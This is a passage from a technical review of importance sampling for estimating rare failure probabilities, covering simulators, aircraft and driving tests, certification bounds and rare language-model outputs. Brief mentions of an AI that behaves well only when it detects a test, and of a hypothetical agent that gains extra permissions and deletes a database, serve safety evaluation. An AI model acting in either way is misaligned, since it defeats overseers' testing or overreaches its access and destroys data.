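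The table shows the average error of the latent cross-entropy estimates and their standard deviation between trials. The last column gives the relative error of simply counting failures among the flow's training runs:

| System | Outcome variables | $p$ | Training runs | Latent search | Counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 0.0072 | 100,000 | +48% ± 7.5% | ±3.7% |
| Cornering racing car | 8 | 0.0062 | 500,000 | −4.0% ± 1.1% | ±1.8% |
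| F-16 ground avoidance | 12 | 0.0043 | 1,000,000 | −61.5% ± 0.1% | ±1.5% |

Counting failures is more accurate in every case, which is not surprising at probabilities this far above break-even. The F-16 estimates agree closely with one another, but all are far too low. The weights are computed under the flow and the ellipsoid, so they cannot correct errors in either.

The latent search is better at producing examples of failures. In the F-16 test, 59% of real failures had a generated sample nearby, compared with 2% when the same cross-entropy search ran directly on the outcomes. Kruse and colleagues also note that an engineer can reuse the trained flow when the definition of failure changes, though counting failures again in stored runs would work too.

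### Repulsive flow mixtures

Helal and Elvira train a mixture of normal distributions and pass its components through one shared flow. The flow learns the overall shape of the failure set, while the components can settle in separate regions. The loss combines the forward and reverse divergences, and the forward share falls from about 50% to 10% during training. The loss also rewards each component for differing from the whole mixture, which pushes the components apart.

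They use 700 batches of 100 runs for training and 2,000 runs for the final estimate, or 72,000 in total. The table gives results over 100 repetitions with two components. The last column is the number of runs plain Monte Carlo would need for the same spread:

| Problem | Inputs | $p$ | Average estimate | Spread | Plain Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear benchmark | 100 | $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 6% | 810 million |
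| Nonlinear benchmark | 300 | $3.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 13% | 160 million |
| Funnel-shaped inputs | 101 | $6.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 3% | 160 million |

These gains remain large even with the training runs included, although the total omits any runs used to tune each method for each example. The benchmark is also easier than its 300 inputs suggest, because failure depends on only four directions: the overall sum and three combinations of the first nine inputs. The funnel problem is a better test of how the methods handle many inputs, because one input sets the scale of the other 100 and all of them affect failure.

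REIN, an earlier method that trains a single flow, gave an average estimate 78% too low on a funnel with 51 inputs. Helal and Elvira describe its errors as stable but biased and report a spread of 3.3%. Their other error measure implies that typical estimates were wrong by a factor of about 400. That is incompatible with such a small spread, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

The number of components still matters. One test has four equally likely failure regions, defined by $|x_1 x_2| \ge 10$, with a total failure probability of $p = 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. The error was 2% with four components but 49% with two, about the same as if two of the regions had been missed. Using ten times as many runs per batch reduced the two-component error only to 38%. Helal and Elvira say the choice is straightforward when the number of failure regions is known, but that number isn't known for an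 unfamiliar simulator.

### Constrained mixtures refined by flows

Lorek and colleagues use a flow only as an optional last step. To reach the failure set, they first fit a normal mixture to roughly the top fifth of runs at rising levels, ignoring the weights. Their lower limit on covariance matrices, mentioned earlier, can stall this search, so the algorithm relaxes it temporarily. They then refit the mixture with the forward or reverse divergence, using weighted samples from the first mixture. A flow can reshape the result further, but the guarantee of finite variance then no longer applies.

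The table converts their results with 16 components into the number of final samples needed for a 10% error, not counting training:

| Problem | Inputs | $p$ | Plain Monte Carlo | Forward | Reverse | Reverse and flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs | 2 | $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 21,000,000 | 520 | 520 | 160 |
| Sum of log-normals | 10 | $4.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 210,000 | 460 | 3,900 | 1,300 |
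| Powell test function | 40 | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3,200,000 | 320,000 | 18,000 | 8,900 |
| Image classifier with noisy weights | 62 | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1,700,000 | 4,600 | 460 | 390 |
| Linear threshold | 100 | $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 430,000 | 350,000 | 370 | 290 |

The reverse divergence does much better on the three problems with the most inputs. A likely reason is that its gradient contains $\log f$, so every sample gives exact information about how the irrelevant inputs should be distributed. The forward fit has to estimate this from weighted failures. With 100 inputs, the mixture has about 82,000 parameters, while a training batch has 25,000 runs.

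Such failures can occur even when the variance is finite. When Lorek and colleagues applied the forward fit at every level, with the covariance limit in place, 20 estimates for the linear problem ranged from $2.0 \times 10^{-9}$ to $7.8 \times 10^{-4}$.

Counting the training runs reduces the flow's advantage most for the less rare events. If training takes five batches, or 125,000 runs, the flow cuts the total number of runs on the linear problem about threefold, compared with a thousandfold when training is left out. On the two discs, it still cuts the total about 170-fold. On the image classifier, training used more samples than it saved. The flow improved the estimate as much as 19,000 extra final samples would have, which is fewer than one training batch.

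Lorek and colleagues also ran the safe cross-entropy method of Gao and Karniadakis, which uses heavy tails early in its search. On a two-input problem with $p = 2.23 \times 10^{-3}$, it gave an accurate estimate of $2.18 \times 10^{-3}$. On the Powell function with 40 inputs, it gave $9.1 \times 10^{-24}$, about 18 orders of magnitude too low, while Lorek and colleagues' own method gave $3.4 \times 10^{-5}$. Gao and Karniadakis had expected the heavy tail to stop helping in high dimensions.

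But the comparison used someone else's implementation of the method, which may partly explain the poor results. On a one-dimensional problem with two failure regions, the estimates from that code had a spread of 55%. Gao and Karniadakis reported 6% on a two-region problem where failure was much rarer.

### Regions that no sample has reached

None of these methods detects a failure region it has never sampled, because the losses and weights depend only on the runs it has made. The effective sample size, a common quality measure for flows, depends only on how even the weights are. If a flow matches the region above 4 perfectly and never samples the one below $-4.04$, all the weights are equal. The effective sample size is then 100% of the actual one, although the estimate is 46% too low. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) and *Analytic Bijections for Smooth and Interpretable Normalizing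 Flows* (2026) both warn about this problem. The 2022 paper also computes the effective sample size using samples of the target from a Markov chain. This can expose a missing region, but only if the chain has reached it.

An engineer can do something similar with failures from other sources, such as incident reports or old test runs, by computing their weights under the trained proposal. For the normal proposal centred at 4, no failure in the upper region has a weight above 0.0004. A known failure at $-4.1$ would have a weight of $4 \times 10^{10}$, which shows, without any new runs, that the proposal barely covers that region.

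Broad sampling can also find regions that a gradient search misses. Lorek and colleagues built a two-input example with three regions, where the slopes around one region lead away from it. None of 1,000 gradient searches from random starting points reached that region, but their level-based search found it with 6, 16 and 18 components. They acknowledge that their method can still miss regions in other problems.

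Broad sampling becomes much less useful as the number of inputs grows. Helal and Elvira draw up to half of their early training samples from a Cauchy distribution, independently for each input, to find regions that the mixture does not cover. With two inputs, many of these samples land at plausible distances. With 100 inputs and a scale of 1, only about 1.5 in a million have every coordinate between $-5$ and 5, where almost all standard normal points lie. Training uses 70,000 samples in total, so probably none of the Cauchy samples will fall in this region.

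## Tests on systems with no known failure structure (from 2018)

In most of the tests so far, the researchers either knew where the failures were or chose a problem simple enough to work it out. Some proposals for making advanced AI safe would require failure probabilities for systems that are less well understood. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of AI systems above some level of capability or risk should have to give quantitative evidence that the systems are safe, to standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants.

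### A bound on the chance of harm

The proposal has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The verifier may produce a proof that no violation can occur, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing time grows. Importance sampling could supply the estimate. If the weights are bounded, it can also supply an upper bound that holds with a chosen confidence.

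Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is too weak, because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also depends on the test conditions resembling later use, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it detects a test.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model, so the approach requires the model to cover every effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, to overestimate the possible effects.

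### What a program hides

If the world model is a program with random choices, the engineer knows the nominal density of every choice, so the weights are exact. But the program may not reveal other information that the earlier methods need:

- Gradients. Branches and discrete choices make the outcome jump, so its derivative is often zero or undefined.
- A usable failure score. A specification may return only "pass" or "fail", and the engineer then has to invent a score to guide the search.
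- The number of failure regions, which determines how many components a mixture needs.
- The effective dimension, meaning the number of directions or choices that determine failure.

### Highway driving

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the cross-entropy method to a realistic driving simulator. In the simulation, a self-driving car shares about two kilometres of a Californian highway with five other vehicles. The researchers got a nominal distribution for human drivers by training neural networks to imitate recorded traffic and treating the 404 weights in the last layer as random. The vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds are also random, bringing the total to more than 400 inputs. The failure score is the shortest time to collision during the run, and a run fails if this score falls below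 a threshold.

They restricted the search heavily to keep the likelihood ratios stable and the simulated drivers realistic. The proposal could shift the mean of each network weight by at most 0.01 and couldn't change the covariance matrix. The table gives failures per million runs, with standard errors, for a car that steers without cameras:

| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 final runs | Plain, 100,000 runs |
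|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 20 ± 14 |
| 0.15 | 81 ± 8 | 66 ± 15 | 100 ± 32 |
| 0.19 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| 0.20 | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,640 ± 140 | 1,850 ± 136 |

Cross-entropy helps at the two strictest thresholds if we count only the final runs, but the search took another 500,000 runs. With all 600,000 runs, plain Monte Carlo would have had a standard error of about 4.5 at the threshold of 0.14, half that of cross-entropy.

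The search helped more with a second car, which steers using rendered camera images. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings from the first car and needed only 20,000 search runs and 50,000 final ones. At the strictest threshold, they estimated 59 ± 18 failures per million. If that estimate is right, plain Monte Carlo with 70,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 29 per million.

However, the cross-entropy estimates for this car were 33% to 56% below the plain ones at all four thresholds. A missed failure region could explain the gap, but so could chance, since the plain estimates rest on about 6 to 34 failures and all come from the same runs. A longer plain run could have settled the question, but none was done for this car.

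The choice of score also affected which failures they found. They measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which gives sideswipes lower values than front or rear collisions. The events below the strictest thresholds therefore included many sideswipes.

### Two aircraft tests

The F-16 tests described earlier show how hard it can be to notice a missing failure region. In the test with 202 inputs, the failure score covered both ground collisions and stalls, but the full-covariance mixtures produced only stalls. Kruse and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of real failures with a generated sample nearby. With the cross-entropy method, coverage was 0.65 for the full-covariance mixture and 0.52 for the low-rank mixture, even though the low-rank mixture found both kinds of failure. Only a visual inspection of the samples revealed the missing collisions.

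In the other F-16 test, Kruse and colleagues also ran cross-entropy on the 12 outcome variables without the latent space. In all 20 trials, the estimates were almost 100% too low after an average of 895,000 samples. The same number of samples from the nominal distribution would have contained about 3,800 failures.

### Learning an outer bound on the failure set

An engineer who can't be sure of finding every failure region can aim for an estimate of the failure probability that is deliberately too high. Mansur Arief and colleagues developed such a method in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. It needs only pass or fail results, but it assumes that the failure set is *orthogonally monotone*, meaning that if an input vector leads to failure, raising any of its components still leads to failure.

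Under this assumption, one passing run proves that a whole rectangle of inputs is safe. If the system tolerates a one-second sensor delay at 30 metres per second, it also tolerates every shorter delay at every lower speed. Any failures must lie outside the rectangles from the passing runs, so the remaining inputs form an outer bound on the failure set.

Suppose two independent exponential delays average one second each, and the system fails if they add up to at least 15 seconds. The failure probability is then $p = 4.9 \times 10^{-6}$. Fourteen passing runs just below the boundary, near $(1,14), (2,13), \dots, (14,1)$, leave an outer set with probability $8.2 \times 10^{-6}$, an upper bound on $p$ that is 1.7 times the true value.

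The outer set has a jagged boundary with many corners, and a tilting proposal would need a component for each dominating point. The method therefore smooths the boundary in three steps:

1. It trains a neural network to separate the passing runs from the failing ones.
2. It adjusts the network's threshold until every input that the network classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles.
3. It finds all the dominating points of the network's failure set with an optimiser and samples from a mixture of tilts.

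The optimiser can use the network's equations even though the simulator's are unknown. The final samples need only the network, with no further simulator runs.

The guarantee, a "relaxed efficiency certificate", limits only underestimation. The estimate falls below $(1-\varepsilon)p$ with probability at most $\delta$, and the required sample size grows only polynomially in $\log(1/p)$. If the network is poor or the passing runs lie far from the boundary, the guarantee still holds, but the estimate may be much too high. This becomes a serious problem with many inputs, because one of the distances in the bound on the overestimate shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ with $n$ training runs and $d$ inputs. Halving that distance for 15 inputs takes about 33,000 times as many runs.

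In a two-input test with $p = 4.1 \times 10^{-24}$, cross-entropy with a single normal distribution gave estimates about 50% too low. The variance divided by the squared mean was below 5%, so the apparent standard error was at most 22%. The new method took its training runs from the same faulty cross-entropy search and still produced a valid upper bound. For a ten-step random walk, its bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability.

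They also tested it on a car that follows another for 60 seconds. The car in front changes its throttle at random every four seconds, giving 15 inputs. In one setting, the outer set made directly from the rectangles had 5,644 dominating points, while the network's had 42. They report that 1,000 runs, which take about 400 seconds, are enough to check whether the crash probability is below $10^{-8}$, and that plain Monte Carlo would take 3.7 months.

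Nobody knows how close these driving bounds are to the truth, because plain Monte Carlo produced no crashes. The certificate also may not strictly apply. Arief and colleagues say the method gives no guarantee for failure sets that are not monotone, and they describe the driving problem as close to monotone, having checked by plotting pairs of the first five inputs with the others fixed. Harder braking by the car in front makes an immediate crash more likely, but it also slows the car behind, which could prevent a later crash. For failure sets that are not monotone, Arief and colleagues suggest learning a transformation that makes them monotone.

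### Certifying a set of initial states

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about the shape of the failure set. The method starts from a set of initial states that a simplified model classifies as safe. It then bounds the probability that a state drawn from the nominal distribution on this set leads to failure in a more detailed simulator.

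The method first searches for failures with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the simulator's result with an estimate of the uncertainty. It usually tests an uncertain state near the predicted failure boundary, but sometimes picks one at random. It then encloses the predicted failures in a polytope and uses the uniform distribution inside it as a surrogate distribution. A defensive mixture combines this surrogate with the nominal distribution, which has a share $\alpha$ of the mixture, so no importance weight exceeds $1/\alpha$.

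The bound comes from an empirical Bernstein inequality, which limits how far a sample mean is likely to be from the true mean, given the sample variance and the largest possible value. Let $V$ be the sample variance of the contributions $\mathbf 1_A w$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ runs,

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2V\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\log(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)\,\alpha} .$$

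The bound holds however poor the surrogate is, but it gets looser when the surrogate misses failures. Missed failures appear only in the nominal share of the samples, where they carry the largest weight, $1/\alpha$, and increase $V$. Suppose $p = 0.001$, $\alpha = 0.5$, and the surrogate matches the zero-variance distribution on the part of the failure set it has found. With a million runs and 95% confidence, the bound is typically this far above $p$:

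| Share of failure probability that the surrogate misses | Excess over $p$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 14% |
| Plain Monte Carlo, for comparison | 5.4% |

The advantage over plain Monte Carlo is gone once the surrogate misses about a tenth of the failure probability.

In the first test, a car must brake to avoid hitting the one in front. The simplified model assumed a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, but the detailed simulation allowed only 3. The true failure probability was about 0.00845, and the gap between the bound and this value shrank almost in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for plain Monte Carlo.

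In the second test, a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables must stay between two heights after its first second of flight. The surrogate missed some failures. Dietrich and colleagues drew 85% of the samples from the nominal distribution and required a confidence of 99.9999%. With a million samples, the bound was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for plain Monte Carlo and a true value of about 0.0137. By their formula, the bound would average 0.0139 with a perfect surrogate and 0.0144 with a useless one, so rounding or chance probably lowered the reported bound.

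Both systems fail about once in 100 runs. For much rarer failures, the last term of the bound becomes the main obstacle. At 95% confidence, it is about $8.6/(\alpha n)$ even if no run fails, whereas plain Monte Carlo gives a bound of $3/n$ after $n$ runs without a failure. This method would need at least 8.6 billion runs to certify that a failure probability is at most $10^{-9}$, nearly three times as many as plain Monte Carlo.

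If the surrogate never samples a failure region with nominal probability $q$, all $n$ runs miss the region with probability about $e^{-\alpha q n}$. A 95% bound that holds for every system must therefore allow for an unseen region with probability up to $3/(\alpha n)$. A sharper inequality can't lower this limit. A smaller bound requires some knowledge of the inputs that no run has reached, which could come from monotonicity, a coupling proof or a constraint solver.

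### Rare outputs of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a known distribution, so the text is a trace. Its weight is the product of its token probabilities under the original model divided by their product under the proposal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often a model produces a rare output in response to a fixed prompt. Their proposal is a modified copy of the model, trained to produce the rare output more often without departing too far from the original.

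They separate two sources of error. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's texts that contain the event, and let $g_A$ be the proposal conditioned on the event. Then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac1n\left(\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2(g^*\|g_A)}{r}\right).$$

The first term measures how rarely the proposal produces the event and is easy to estimate. The second is large when the proposal *under-covers* some texts that contain the event, meaning that it produces them much less often, relative to other texts containing it, than the original model does. Under-covered texts seldom appear in a sample, so the observed weights can look similar even when the true variance is enormous.

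To check their estimates, they needed events whose probabilities they could compute in another way. Most of the events are the appearance of a chosen token $v$ somewhere in a text $y$ of length $L$. For such an event, each text from the original model supplies an unbiased estimate of $p$, even if $v$ never appears in it:

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} P(y_\ell = v \mid y_{<\ell})\;\mathbf 1\{v \text{ has not appeared before position } \ell\} .$$

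This gave reference values with errors of about 1% for events as rare as $10^{-9}$.

The tests covered 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with texts of up to 50 tokens. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, 128 samples put 95% of repeated estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average. For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for plain Monte Carlo. Counting the computation for training, the method was still about 950 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo.

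The gains were smaller for events that require several words. The table shows results for ten-token texts, again with 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. A gain below 1 means that plain Monte Carlo needed less computation:

| Required words | $p$ | Plain samples | Proposal samples | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "people", in order | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 29,000 | 256 | 0.42 |
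| "the", "was", "connect", in order | $1.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2,400,000 | 1,152 | 35 |
| "the", "was", "people", any order | $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 5,900 | 384 | 0.09 |
| "the", "was", "connect", any order | $3.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 |

Yang and colleagues measure accuracy by the factor by which an estimate is off, because the usual mean squared relative error can make a method look better when it misses failures. An underestimate never adds more than 1 to that error, while one large overestimate can add thousands. The estimates for one token with a probability near $10^{-10}$ were the worst in the comparison and mostly too low, yet this token showed the largest improvement over plain Monte Carlo by mean squared error.

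These tests gave the training a very good guide, the probability of the required token at each position. Many harmful events have no such guide. For an event in which an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes a database, one suggestion is to train on a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command. This can work even if the full event doesn't occur in most of the resulting runs. But if the guide leaves out one way of causing the event, the rest of the training can't recover it.

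### Whether the methods transfer

These tests suggest that importance sampling can work on complicated programs. O'Kelly and colleagues could compute the weights without analysing the renderer or the network that steered the car. The language-model tests also show that a complicated failure structure can be learned. GPT-2 has about $10^{235}$ possible texts of 50 tokens, and a required token can appear at any position and after many different phrases. Training simple families of proposals with gradients gave a measurable gain on these texts, but two cross-entropy baselines with the same families did not, so the search algorithm mattered too.

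However, a failure region that the proposal never reaches can't be detected from the weights, even when they are correct. The F-16 tests are the clearest evidence, because the estimates agreed closely across trials but were almost 100% too low. Kruse and colleagues could detect the error only because the failures were common enough for plain Monte Carlo to give a reference value. If the true probability had been $10^{-8}$, the same close agreement would have looked like a precise estimate of a very low failure probability.

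The two groups of tests differ in how well the search signal covers the ways a system can fail. When the search is for a single token, the token's probability at each position guides the search towards every text that contains it. The F-16 score also covered both kinds of failure, but the full-covariance search evidently found stalls more easily than the other kind. With an unfamiliar world model, the engineer may not know which kinds of failure the score should cover.

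None of these tests combines a very rare failure, an unknown failure structure and a trustworthy reference value. Such a test is hard to build because getting a reference value for a very rare event usually requires knowing its structure. An engineer can loosen the failure threshold until plain Monte Carlo can check the estimate, but the failures at the looser threshold may differ in kind. In the highway simulator, for example, sideswipes have the shortest times to collision, so they would make up a smaller share of failures at a looser threshold.
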